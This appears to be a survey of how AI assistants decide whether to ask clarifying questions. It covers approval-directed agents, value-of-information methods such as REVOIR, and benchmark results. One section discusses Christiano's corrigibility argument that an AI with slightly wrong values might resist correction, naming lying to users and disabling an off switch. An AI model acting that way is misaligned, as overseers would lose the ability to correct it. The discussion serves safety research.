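An approval-directed agent chooses one action at a time by predicting how the user would rate it. When rating a question, she can consider whether answering it today would lead to a better booking tomorrow, so the agent does not need to work that out itself. Whether it asks therefore depends on how she rates its actions.

The figures here follow from the ones already given, though neither Christiano nor Neth works through the hotel example in this way. Rob thinks that Alice's utility from the hotel lies between −40 and 60, and asking her a question lowers her utility by *c* points, where *c* is small. He predicts the rating that a fully informed Alice would give, and she would know what the hotel is worth to her.

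Suppose first that she rates each action by its consequences. Booking gets a rating equal to the hotel's value to her, which averages 10. Asking gets the hotel's value minus *c* if she would like it, and −*c* if she wouldn't, because Rob then wouldn't book it. Asking averages 18 − *c*, so Rob asks if *c* is less than 8.

Now suppose she gives the best action 1 and all the others 0. The best action is to book the hotel at once if she would like it and to do nothing if she wouldn't, since in either case a question would only waste her time. Asking is never the best action, so it always gets 0.

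| Rob's action | Expected rating by consequences | Expected rating with 1 for the best action and 0 for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Book the hotel | 10 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.4 |
| Ask Alice first | 18 − *c* | 0 |

On the second scale, Rob books without asking. Alice gets 10 points on average, when asking would have given her nearly 18. If no points were deducted for asking, it would tie for best and earn a 1 in every case, but even the smallest deduction reduces its expected rating from 1 to 0.

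The same scale led Arthur to drive over the bridge in Christiano's example. Suppose that Arthur could also phone Hugh first, which would lower the rating by 0.001. Arthur believes that Hugh already knows whether the bridge will hold, so it predicts that he would never consider the call the best action, and it does not call. With the graded ratings used earlier (1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for the detour and 0 for a fatal crossing), Arthur would call. It would then cross in 99 per cent of cases and take the detour in the rest, for an expected rating of 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.995 − 0.001, or about 0.999, compared with 0.995 for taking the detour without calling.

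Christiano proposes two remedies for the problem in the bridge example. Hugh can rate each outcome by how good or bad it is, as on the graded scale. Or he can keep the scale of 1 and 0 but give the 1 to the action that was best given what Arthur knew. Either remedy would also lead Rob to ask about the hotel. With the second, Alice would take into account how little Rob knew about her taste and give the 1 to asking, provided that *c* is less than 8.

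Rating by consequences requires her to put numbers on outcomes and predict what Rob will do with her reply, but she doesn't need to know what he believes. If she instead rates by what was best given his knowledge, she has to know how uncertain he is, and if she overestimates how well he knows her, she will think the question unnecessary and give it a lower rating. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably use both remedies, and that this is easier if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities it is considering.

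An approval-directed design can undervalue clarifying questions if it takes the natural view that true approval comes from a user who understands everything relevant, including her own tastes. The more she knows, the less use she has for a question she could answer herself. The design therefore has to specify that she is judging the act of an assistant that lacks her knowledge, or else have her rate the act by its consequences.

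Her ratings must also be consistent from one step to the next. A question is worth 18 − *c* only if Rob acts on the reply, which he will do if he predicts a low rating for booking after Alice says no. If Alice liked Rob to ask but rated the booking by how quickly he made it, he might ask, hear her refusal and book the room anyway. Christiano says more generally that if Hugh is coherent, a series of steps he rates highly will add up to behaviour he approves of.

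### When the AI's picture of the user is slightly wrong

Christiano argues in *Corrigibility* that an AI that accepts correction only as a means to an end is fragile. If it defers to the user because doing so serves the long-term values they share, a slight divergence in values could make them adversaries. He thinks the same could happen in an assistance game, where the AI infers the user's values. If its method leads to slightly different conclusions from those she would reach on reflection, the AI will pursue its own version of her values. He considers this quite likely, because the AI's model of her will inevitably be wrong in some way.

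A small error in Rob's estimate does little harm in the hotel example, at least with a single booking. Suppose the true range is −40 to 60 but Rob's estimate is 10 points too favourable, at −30 to 70. He values Alice's answer at 4.5 points when it is worth 8. If a question takes 5 points from Alice, he doesn't ask, and she ends up 3 points worse off on average than if he had asked. If it takes 4 or less, he asks anyway and the error makes no difference.

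With an error of 40 points, however, Rob's range is 0 to 100, and he thinks her answer is worth nothing. He won't ask even if asking is almost no trouble, and she loses nearly 8 points each time. His mistake about hotels also makes him think he has no need to check. Christiano's adversaries are a more extreme case, in which the AI is also powerful enough to gain by preventing a correction. His argument gives a reason to worry about this, but it doesn't show how small an error could cause it.

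If Rob asks because Alice wants him to, he is protected from that particular mistake. However much he overrates the hotel, he still predicts that she would want to see it before he paid. Christiano gives a reason to think that predictions about the AI's own conduct are easy. Judging whether a plan would mislead the user should be much simpler than inventing a misleading one, and an AI should get better at such judgments as it becomes more capable.

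This argument is convincing for gross misconduct, such as lying to the user or disabling the off switch. It is less convincing for ordinary questions, because people vary in how often they want an assistant to interrupt them, and the same person may want to be asked before an expensive booking but not before a cheap one. If Rob has seen Alice approve a dozen train tickets without comment, he may predict that she would rather not be asked about the hotel either. If he is wrong about that, he will fail to ask, just as he would if he were wrong about the hotel itself. Christiano says that his argument mostly applies to situations similar to those in the AI's training, and that learned corrigibility can't by itself protect against failures of the predictor.

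Asking for the sake of approval can also produce poor questions. If Rob knows only that Alice likes him to check with her, he might ask whether she would enjoy a comfortable room near the venue, then book the one he had already chosen. She would disapprove if she understood that her reply couldn't change his choice, so a true measure of her approval would rule out such a question, but her reported approval might not.

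An AI that asks because it needs the answer is much better at deciding what to ask than one that asks because the user wants to be asked. It can rank questions by how much each would improve its choice and drop those that could change nothing, even in situations the user has never considered. A reader's comment on *Corrigibility* also defends such an AI against the charge that it is fragile. The commenter imagines an AI that aims at what people would want if they knew everything relevant, and knows that it is unsure what that is. Deceiving people into changing their wishes would not count as success. The AI would also know that a search through many options tends to favour those it has overrated, so it would judge uncertain options by a pessimistic estimate. The commenter thinks this AI would correct its own errors over time, much as Christiano expects of an approval-directed one. The proposal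 depends on the designers getting these starting assumptions right, including how pessimistic the estimates should be.

A designer could try to have both advantages by counting the wish to be asked as part of what matters to the user. Suppose Alice would lose 3 points if Rob spent her money without asking, and a question costs her 1. He would then ask even with a range of 0 to 100, where her answer tells him nothing useful. But other considerations can outweigh the 3 points. If there is a one in ten chance that someone else will take the room while he waits, asking is worth 0.9 × 50 − 1 = 44 and booking at once is worth 50 − 3 = 47, so he books. If he had taken her wish as an instruction, he would have asked. Booking at once is better for Alice if he is right about the hotel, but she wanted to be asked so that she could check his judgment about it.

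## How is the decision to ask built into assistants, and how well does it work?

In the hotel examples, the assistant started with a list of what the user might want, a probability for each possibility and a rating for every result. An assistant built on a language model starts with only a request in ordinary words, which is often ambiguous, and has to estimate the rest before it can compare asking with acting.

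*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* presents REVOIR, a method that uses a language model's estimates to calculate whether a question is worth asking.

### The conversation as an assistance game

REVOIR treats the conversation as an assistance game. The state of the game consists of the outside world, such as which rooms are free, and everything the two players have said so far. The user moves first by making a request, and the players then take turns. On its turn, the assistant can ask a question or act, for instance by booking a room or giving an answer. As in other assistance games, both players receive the same reward, which depends on an intent, θ, that only the user knows:

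reward = G(result, θ) − C(messages)

G measures how well the final result fits the user's intent and counts only when the conversation ends. C is the burden on the user of reading and writing messages. In one version of the game, the conversation ends as soon as the assistant acts. In the other, the user decides whether to accept the result or correct it.

If the assistant assumes a fixed model of how the user replies, it can treat the game as a single-agent decision problem in which her intent is hidden. A problem like this, where an agent acts step by step without seeing the whole situation, is called a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP). Solving it exactly would mean covering every conversation the two might have, which is not feasible when a question can be any sentence, so REVOIR looks only one exchange ahead.

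### How REVOIR chooses

REVOIR begins by guessing what the user means. A language model writes several possible intents (five in one set of tests) and scores from 0 to 10 how well each fits the conversation. Dividing each score by the total gives a weight, *b*(θ), that serves as a probability. The weights approximate Bayes' rule, which the assistant used for the train ticket:

new *b*(θ) ∝ old *b*(θ) × P(reply | θ)

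The symbol ∝ means that the assistant rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

The model then drafts an action and scores it against each possible intent. The value of taking that action, if it ends the conversation, is the weighted average of the scores minus the burden of reading the message:

V<sub>act</sub> = Σ<sub>θ</sub> *b*(θ) G(action, θ) − C(action)

To value a question, the model imagines a user with each of the guessed intents and writes the answer she would give. After each imagined answer it revises the weights, drafts a new action and scores that. The value of asking is

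V<sub>ask</sub> = average of V<sub>act</sub> after the answer − C(question) − C(answer).

REVOIR picks the best of several candidate questions and asks it only if V<sub>ask</sub> is greater than V<sub>act</sub>. REVOIR calls the average in this formula the "value of information". This average includes what the assistant could have achieved without asking, so V<sub>act</sub> has to be subtracted to get the value of information as defined earlier.

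In the conference trip example, suppose the assistant assigns a weight of 0.6 to the user caring most about price and 0.4 to her caring most about flexibility. A cheap room that she can't cancel scores 1 if she cares most about price and 0 if she cares most about flexibility. A more expensive room that she can cancel scores the reverse. If the assistant books the cheap room without asking, V<sub>act</sub> is 0.6. If it asks first, it will score 1 whatever she says.

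REVOIR penalizes messages that exceed a word budget. A message within the budget has no penalty, and one that exceeds it by a tenth has a penalty of 0.1. If the user is willing to read 20 words and the question has 22, the penalty for asking is 0.1, provided her answer is short. V<sub>ask</sub> is then 0.9, so the assistant asks.

The theorem that free information cannot hurt assumes that the assistant will choose the best action after the answer. A language model may draft a poor one. Suppose that rewards span a range of *D*, and that each draft has a probability of at least 1 − δ of coming within ε of the best possible reward. If the assistant takes the best of *K* independent drafts, asking is sure to pay on average when the answer would raise the best possible reward by more than

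ε + (*D* − ε)δ<sup>*K*</sup>,

before subtracting the burden of asking. With *D* = 1, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, this margin is about 0.34 for one draft and 0.05 for five. An assistant that drafts badly may therefore gain nothing from a good answer.

### When the user can correct the assistant

If the user can reject a result and explain what she meant, acting also produces information. REVOIR adds this to the value of acting:

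V<sub>act</sub> = immediate value + P(correction) × (value of acting again − C(correction))

It estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of the most likely intent, which is 0.4 in the hotel case. Suppose the assistant only recommends a room and the user books it herself. If her correction runs one word over a 20-word budget, the value drops by 0.05. Recommending the cheap room is then worth 0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.98, which is more than the 0.9 from asking, so the assistant should recommend it and wait for any objection. But if the assistant pays for a room that she can't cancel, her correction comes too late, so it should ask first.

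REVOIR's estimate of the chance of a correction is crude because it doesn't depend on what the assistant proposes. If the assistant recommended the flexible room, which the user would reject with probability 0.6, REVOIR would still estimate a 0.4 chance of a correction.

### Tests of REVOIR

ADAPT is a simulated household in which an AI prepares meals for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. The AI is scored on the share of preferences it satisfies. REVOIR, running on the model Llama-3.1-70B with examples of users' preferences to guide its guesses, satisfied 56 to 59 per cent. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task satisfied 44 per cent, and REVOIR asked about one-fifth as many questions. The 59 per cent is for users who were among the examples, so 56 per cent is a better guide to how REVOIR would do with someone new. Without examples,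 it satisfied about 50 per cent.

REVOIR with examples also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked. Without a penalty for asking, extra answers can't make an ideal decision-maker choose worse, so the difference must come from which questions the assistants asked and how well they used the replies.

The other test, CondAmbigQA, consists of ambiguous factual questions. For example, the answer to "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" depends on the version of the film. A language model scored the final answers from 0 to 1 against the interpretation the user had in mind. The table shows results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. The information-gain version of REVOIR is designed to reduce uncertainty about the user's intent instead of improving the answer. ReAct is a common method in which the model reasons in words before each step, without calculating the value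 of a question.

| Method | Questions, if the first answer is final | Score | Questions + corrections, if the user can correct | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 + 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REVOIR, largest word budget | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 + 1.27 | 0.562 |
| Information gain, smallest budget | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 + 1.39 | 0.560 |
| Information gain, largest budget | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 + 1.67 | 0.556 |
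| ReAct | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 + 0.64 | 0.568 |
| Answer without asking | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 |

The differences in score are small, but the available range was also narrow. The same model scored only 0.619 when it saw the correct answer and had to put it in its own words. At its best, REVOIR closed a little under half of the gap between the score for answering without asking and 0.619 when the first answer was final, and about 60 per cent when users could correct the answer.

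REVOIR asked about half as many questions when users could make corrections as when they couldn't. The information-gain version asked about the same number in both cases, and ReAct asked more when corrections were possible. Asking fewer questions didn't always save the user effort. With the smallest budget, REVOIR's questions and corrections together rose from 1.94 to 2.24, but the total fell at all larger budgets.

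More reasoning did not lead to more questions. REVOIR's developers ran ReAct on GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, and at every level above "low" it asked very few clarifying questions. They suggest that the model spends the extra effort composing an answer rather than considering whether it needs to ask. Accuracy did not rise steadily with effort either.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did better without asking than with any of the questioning methods when it did more than minimal reasoning. It tended to give long answers covering several interpretations, such as a list of every actor who had played Santa, and the marking scheme did not penalise length. This is sometimes a sensible alternative to asking, but it doesn't work when the assistant has to act on a single interpretation, such as when it pays for one hotel room.

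Language models played the users in both tests. On CondAmbigQA, human readers agreed with the simulated user's verdicts in 72 of 89 conversations. The simulated user was stricter than the humans, who would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected, so real people might correct the assistant less often. In another test, the simulated user gave non-answers such as "I don't remember exactly" to a fifth of the requests for clarification. REVOIR does not account for such replies, but its accuracy held up, while ReAct's fell as they became more common.

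### Information gain and the value of information

The information-gain version of REVOIR asks more questions because it has a different aim. *Expected information gain* is the amount by which an answer is likely to reduce uncertainty, usually measured as entropy:

H(*b*) = −Σ<sub>θ</sub> *b*(θ) log<sub>2</sub> *b*(θ)

A fair coin toss has 1 bit of entropy, and a choice among four equally likely options has 2 bits. The expected gain from a question is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer.

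Suppose the assistant is choosing the room for the conference and can ask the user one of two questions. It could ask which of four breakfasts she prefers. It has no idea, but the hotel serves all four. Or it could ask whether she wants to be able to cancel, with the same ratings and probabilities of 60 and 40 per cent as before.

| Question | Expected information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
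| Which breakfast do you prefer? | 2 bits | 0 points |
| Do you want to be able to cancel? | 0.97 bits | 4 points |

An assistant that maximises information gain asks about breakfast. Her answer tells it more about her but has no effect on the booking.

Information gain also ignores how serious a mistake would be. Suppose the assistant knows that the user cares most about price, so the room is worth 10 to her. But there is a 5 per cent chance that its feather bedding would make her ill, an outcome worth −100. Booking without asking is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Asking about allergies first is worth 9.5, because the assistant would avoid the room if she was allergic. Her answer is worth 5 points, more than the answer about cancellation, but it provides only 0.29 bits.

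The value of an answer equals its information gain when the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the assistant assigns to the true intent, because reducing uncertainty is then the whole task. The two measures also give similar results when each intent calls for a different action and all mistakes are about equally bad. CondAmbigQA nearly meets these conditions, which probably explains why the two versions had similar scores. Even there, the information-gain version kept asking questions after the answers had stopped helping.

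Information gain can still produce a useful assistant. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, used it to train a small language model that watches another AI at work and interrupts with questions for the user. They rewarded each question by

(1/*L*) × [log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log P(goal | conversation)],

where *L* is the length of the written goal. The reward is positive if the exchange made the user's true goal more probable in the model's estimation, and staying silent earns 0. Deng and colleagues could calculate this because they knew each simulated user's goal.

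The system was tested on τ-Bench, where an AI handles customer requests using a company's software. The small model was trained only on retail tasks, then tested on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Across five AIs, clarification raised the average success rate from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, with about 1.2 questions per task. With a larger model that lacked this training, the AIs asked 2.6 questions per task and the success rate was 23.0 per cent, slightly lower than without clarification.

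These users had specific requests, so learning the goal was usually relevant to the task. But the reward averages over the whole written goal, so an assistant can get as much reward for learning a detail that changes nothing as for learning one that determines which ticket to buy.

### A fixed cost for each question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, make the same comparison as REVOIR but with a simpler penalty for asking, a fixed amount *c* per question. The assistant asks the question with the highest value of information if that value exceeds *c* and otherwise acts. A language model assigns probabilities to a list of possibilities and predicts the replies to yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.

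Dong and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. The models had to identify an animal from a list of 100, diagnose one of 15 illnesses, predict which of three flights a traveller would prefer, and shop for a product that the user had described incompletely. Correctly identifying the animal earned 1 point, and a correct diagnosis earned 10.

The difference in stakes affects when the assistant stops asking. In one pair of conversations, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, it asked 8 questions about an animal and 13 about a patient. A method that stops at 90 per cent confidence would have asked 17 questions about the animal but only 9 about the patient, and would have given the wrong diagnosis.

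The main results for these two domains combine the scores for ten animal games and one diagnosis. With a penalty of 0.01 per question, GPT-4.1 scored 14.14 using the value of information and 11.49 using the best confidence threshold. It scored slightly higher, 14.40, by asking all the questions it could, because the penalty was so small. With a penalty of 0.05, the value-of-information method scored 9.07 and the best alternative 8.30. The method was also ahead in the flight task at both penalties. In the shopping task with a penalty of 0.05, it scored 0.52, while an assistant that asked nothing scored 0.54.

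Dong and colleagues also tested a wider range of costs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, again on animals and illnesses. They compared their method with whichever alternative turned out best at each cost.

| Cost per question | Best alternative | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | 0 (asking nothing) | −0.96 |

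This is a demanding comparison, because nobody would know the best alternative in advance. But the last row shows a fault in the method, which did worse than asking nothing at a cost of 0.20. With correct probabilities, it should do at least as well on average, since it asks only when it expects to gain, so it must have overestimated what the answers were worth. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for illnesses than for animals. Choosing the question with the highest estimated value also favours overestimates. Carey warned of a similar problem with searching for the action with the highest predicted approval.

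### When the answer arrives

An assistant often takes many steps to finish a task, and it could ask a question at any of them. If it waits, it may find that it doesn't need to ask, as in the example of the hotel's cancellation terms. But the steps it takes in the meantime may rest on a wrong assumption.

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this with a simple upper limit on the value of an answer that arrives at time *t*:

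value at *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*))

*C*(*t*) is the share of the steps so far that depended on the missing fact. If that share is 60 per cent, the answer keeps at most 40 per cent of its original value. The formula gives every step equal weight, although paying for a room that can't be cancelled commits the assistant far more than ten searches do.

To measure the effect, Gulati and colleagues took 84 tasks from three benchmarks and removed a piece of information from each. An AI began the task without this information and received it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the steps that a fully informed run would take. The AI couldn't ask for the information earlier. The table gives the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks with software tools.

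| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Where to find the data | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The AI needed information about the goal almost at once. Information about the data lost its value more gradually, perhaps because the AI could find some of it by exploring.

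The results of Gulati and colleagues don't support their conclusion, as a general rule, that an answer after the midpoint of a task is worse than none. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, AIs that learned the goal 90 per cent of the way through still had a success rate of 0.71, compared with 0.46 for those that never learned it. On MCP-Atlas, late information about data appeared to do harm, but the difference was only about two of 28 combinations of task and model. On the third benchmark, a simulated company, it made little difference when the AIs learned the goal, and they usually failed even with full information.

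In a separate test on the simulated company, three models could ask a simulated user questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of 100 sessions, with its first question coming on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23, with its first question coming on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude succeeded in 11 per cent of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3 per cent, so asking more often did not by itself produce better results.

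### Finding the facts that matter

These tests show whether an assistant asked and how well it did, but not whether it asked about the right things. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built the Ask2Decide benchmark to measure this in *From Questions to Decisions*. In each of its 43 tasks, an AI must make a plan, such as a delivery route or a staff rota. The AI's records are incomplete or out of date, and a person called the operator knows the missing facts. Since a computer can solve most of these planning problems exactly, Tang and colleagues could calculate how much each fact matters.

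They first defined the *loss* of a plan, which is 0 for the best possible plan and 1 for one that can't be carried out. The importance of a fact is then its *regret*:

regret = min<sub>plan</sub> max(loss if the fact is false, loss if the fact is true)

An AI that doesn't know the fact picks the plan whose worse case is least bad, and the regret is the loss in that case. If one plan is best either way, the regret is 0 and the AI doesn't need to ask. The calculation uses no probabilities, which avoids arguments about the AI's prior but makes an unlikely fact count as much as a likely one.

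One task is to blend ingredients for sweets. The true price of glucose syrup is higher than the recorded price, which lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the regret is 0. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and the regret is 0.093. An AI that asked about whatever affected profits would ask about both prices.

The importance of a fact also depends on what the AI already knows. In a task about shared rides, vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00 instead of 11:40. This fact has a regret of 0.353 for an AI that has only the records, but 0.007 for one that knows all the other missing facts. A 25-minute limit on each ride has a regret of 0 when the AI has only the records and 0.141 once it knows the other facts. Methods like REVOIR that look only one question ahead can miss such a fact, because no single question seems to lead to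 a better plan.

Tang and colleagues paired many of the important facts with a similar fact that doesn't change the best plan. In the ride task, vehicle 2 must also be back early, but the best plan already allows for that. An AI that understands the problem should ask about vehicle 1 more readily than about vehicle 2. The table shows how four models did.

| Model | Questions per task | Loss of first plan | Loss when told every fact | Important facts learned | Lookalikes learned |
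|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

All four models were much better at planning than at finding out what to plan for. GPT-6.1 Sol was the best, yet its first plan was impossible to carry out in 58 per cent of the tasks. The models learned the important facts only slightly more often than the lookalikes. On 17 of the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions on average and learned 37 per cent of the important facts and 39 per cent of the lookalikes, so there was no sign that its questions targeted the important facts.

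Letting the AI revise a rejected plan twice reduced the average losses to between 0.42 and 0.62. Even GLM-5.3 Flash, which had hardly asked anything, improved considerably. The final result can therefore be good even when the AI asks poor questions, as long as the user is willing to keep rejecting plans.

Tang and colleagues also recorded 79 sessions in which 19 participants played the operator, with notes that listed the missing facts. When the AI proposed a wrong plan, 43 per cent of the participants' replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 per cent for an ordinary simulated user. For the main tests, Tang and colleagues therefore used a simulated operator that they had adjusted to answer more like the participants.

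This finding matters for REVOIR, which relies on corrections. In its tests, the simulated user always followed a rejection with a sentence clarifying what she meant. A plain "no" is enough to identify the right room when there are only two, but it leaves nine possibilities when there are ten.

### What a question costs

The five methods treat the cost of a question in different ways, and each choice settles a different part of the assistant's behaviour.

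| Work | Cost of a question | Effect of this choice |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR on CondAmbigQA | Words beyond a budget for each message | Favours short questions, which are free however many there are |
| Dong and colleagues | A fixed amount per question | Limits the number of questions, but a hard one costs no more than an easy one |
| Deng and colleagues | None, with a reward of 0 for silence | Discourages only questions that make the goal less clear |
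| Gulati and colleagues | Work the AI does before the answer that a fully informed run would not include | Favours early questions, but ignores the burden on the user |
| Tang and colleagues | None, up to a limit of 15 replies from the operator | Makes the order of questions matter, but not a few questions more or less |

Even when an assistant isn't penalised for asking questions, it can ask too many. Deng and colleagues varied the maximum number of questions allowed and found that the success rate rose from about 15 per cent with none to over 21 per cent at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell. They suggest that the extra exchanges distracted the AI. In the timing study's simulated company, the share of work wasted rose from zero when the answer came 10 per cent of the way through the task to 22 per cent when it came 90 per cent of the way through.

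A numerical penalty for each question determines how much user effort a better result is worth. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a correct diagnosis earned 10 points and each question deducted 0.05, so in principle it would be worth a patient's while to answer 200 questions to get the right diagnosis instead of a wrong one. On ADAPT, REVOIR's developers set the penalty at 0.0005 per question, which makes 20 questions equivalent to one percentage point of satisfied preferences. They set it so low because the competing methods did not penalize questions. With such a small penalty, REVOIR asked few questions on ADAPT mainly because it estimated that further answers would add little.

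The rate can also change which method looks best. On CondAmbigQA, with Llama-3.1-8B and no corrections, REVOIR did best if the user would give up more than 0.008 of the score to avoid each question. Below that rate, a method that took a vote among 20 attempts by the model did better, though it needed more than three times as much computation.

Dong and colleagues regard their fixed cost as a first approximation and call for research with real users. An assistant that serves its user's true approval would need to know how she feels about being asked, which varies from moment to moment. In the conference example, her answer is worth 4 points, and an interruption costs 1 point normally but 6 while she is on stage. If there is a one in three chance that she is on stage, the expected cost is about 2.7 points, so asking still gains about 1.3. If the assistant can check the conference programme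 first and ask only when she is free, it gains 3 points two-thirds of the time, or 2 on average. The programme is therefore worth about 0.7 points because it shows when to ask, even though it contains nothing about hotels.

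## Do systems trained on human approval learn to ask?

REVOIR and similar methods calculate the value of a question while the assistant is running. Without such a calculation, an assistant relies on habits from training to decide whether to ask. Much of that training uses ratings from people or from models that stand in for them. Whether ratings teach an assistant to ask depends heavily on how much of the conversation the rater sees.

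### What the rater of a single reply sees

In RLHF, annotators typically read a conversation and rank several candidates for the assistant's next message. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this makes a clarifying question hard to judge, because the annotator never sees what the assistant would have done with the user's answer. A full response that guesses the user's meaning can easily look better than a question that leaves the request unanswered.

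The conference trip shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the assistant's developers collect ratings from many users like her, 60 per cent of whom care most about price and 40 per cent about flexibility. If they all read the terms, a message saying that the assistant has booked the room gets 10 from the first group and −10 from the second, for an average of 2. A message asking about cancellation gets −1 from everyone, because having no room yet is worth 0 and the interruption takes off 1 point.

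Now suppose the raters wait until the user has answered and the assistant has acted. Only the price-minded users get a room, so the average value is 6, or 5 after subtracting 1 for the interruption.

| Assistant's first message | Rating of that message alone | Rating of the whole exchange |
|---|---|---|
| "I have booked the room" | 2 | 2 |
| "Do you want to be able to cancel?" | −1 | 5 |

Training on the first column favours booking by 3 points, and training on the second favours asking by 3. If the later turn is weighted by *w*, between 0 and 1, asking is worth 6*w* − 1 and booking is worth 2, so the assistant learns to ask only if *w* is more than one half.

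The evidence that training on human approval has made real systems ask less is only suggestive. Zhang and colleagues "speculate" that language models seldom ask because raters judge single replies. *STaR-GATE* (Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research that found only a correlation between RLHF and fewer attempts to ask follow-up questions.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the mechanism with a user who wanted a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied code at once, but the code was wrong, and it also converted everything to lower case and deleted common words, which the user had not requested. The other reply was a question about such choices. A language model that rated the helpfulness of each reply in isolation gave the wrong code the higher rating. When Wu and colleagues instead scored the replies by the simulated conversations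 that followed, the question scored much higher.

### Rewarding what follows a question

In STaR-GATE, one language model plays a user with a written life story, and a second model, the questioner, has to help the user without seeing the story. GPT-4, which sees the story, writes an ideal response to the user's request. The questioner holds ten conversations about the request, asking up to three questions in each. Andukuri and colleagues train it on the conversation that makes the ideal response most probable, and repeat the process. After two rounds, the questioner's final responses were better than the original model's on 72 per cent of test tasks, where 50 per cent would mean no improvement.

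Some of this had little to do with the particular user. The ideal response also became more probable over the rounds when a different, randomly chosen user gave the replies, though it stayed much less probable than with the right user's replies. The method also has no penalty for asking. A version trained on questions alone became worse at giving answers, so Andukuri and colleagues added the model's own final responses to the training data to keep it from only asking questions.

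Zhang and colleagues trained a model to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering directly. They took search queries for which different people had given different answers, such as one about "football", and treated each answer as what one simulated user wanted. If the model asked a question, each simulated user replied, and the model then answered each of them separately. They ranked both questions and direct answers by the share of users who ended up with the answer they wanted, and ties went to the direct answer. The model learned to favour the higher-ranked response.

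In the hotel case, this method would favour the question because it counts satisfied users, and booking suits 60 users out of 100 while asking leads to the right action for all 100. If each user had instead voted for one of the two exchanges, the 60 price-minded users would have voted for booking at once, which gives them 10 points instead of 9. They would have outvoted the 40 users who stood to lose 10 points, even though everyone had seen the whole exchange.

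The table shows scores from 0 to 100 for three small models. Each score combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of the wanted answers that it found.

| Training | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, after imitating example questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then trained on single-reply ratings | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
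| Always asks, then trained on the answers that follow | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The third and fourth rows use the same candidate questions and differ only in how the training ranks them. In the third, the ratings come from a model trained on more than 3.8 million comparisons between single replies written by various language models. These ratings improved the questions a little for two of the three models and made them slightly worse for Llama 3. Ranking by results, as in the fourth row, improved them for all three, by 5 to 7 points over imitation. Single-reply ratings are evidently a poor way to distinguish good questions from bad ones. But since the models in both rows always asked, the comparison doesn't test whether such ratings make a model ask less.

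Counting the later turn taught the models in the last row to ask better questions, but much less about when to ask them. They asked about 56 to 61 per cent of the time. A model that asked only where questions helped most should gain more from each one than a model that always asks. For Llama 2, however, each question added about 6 points on average over answering directly, compared with nearly 12 for the model that always asked. When Zhang and colleagues chose at random when to ask, at the same overall rate, the score fell only from 24.3 to 23.4.

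Unlike most real users, the simulated users also knew the answer they were looking for. Zhang and colleagues discarded any reply that contained the answer, but a reply can still hint at it. This may partly explain why asking raised Llama 2's score from 25.4 to 38.3 on queries with only one interpretation, where there was nothing to clarify.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

CollabLLM looks further ahead. For each possible reply, a language model playing the user continues the conversation several times, and the reply's reward is the average, over these continuations, of

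task success − min(λ × length, 1) + judge's score.

Length is the amount of text in the conversation, λ sets how heavily length counts, and the judge is a language model that scores from 0 to 1 how engaging the conversation was. Looking two turns ahead balanced the quality of the result well against the computing required. The judge's score makes the results harder to interpret, because a question may make a conversation more engaging even if the answer is useless.

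Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in this way and compared it with the same model instructed to ask questions. With a simulated user, the trained model solved 13.0 per cent of programming problems and 16.5 per cent of mathematics problems, while the instructed model solved 11.0 and 12.5 per cent. The trained model also used less text. The instructed model sometimes asked unnecessary questions.

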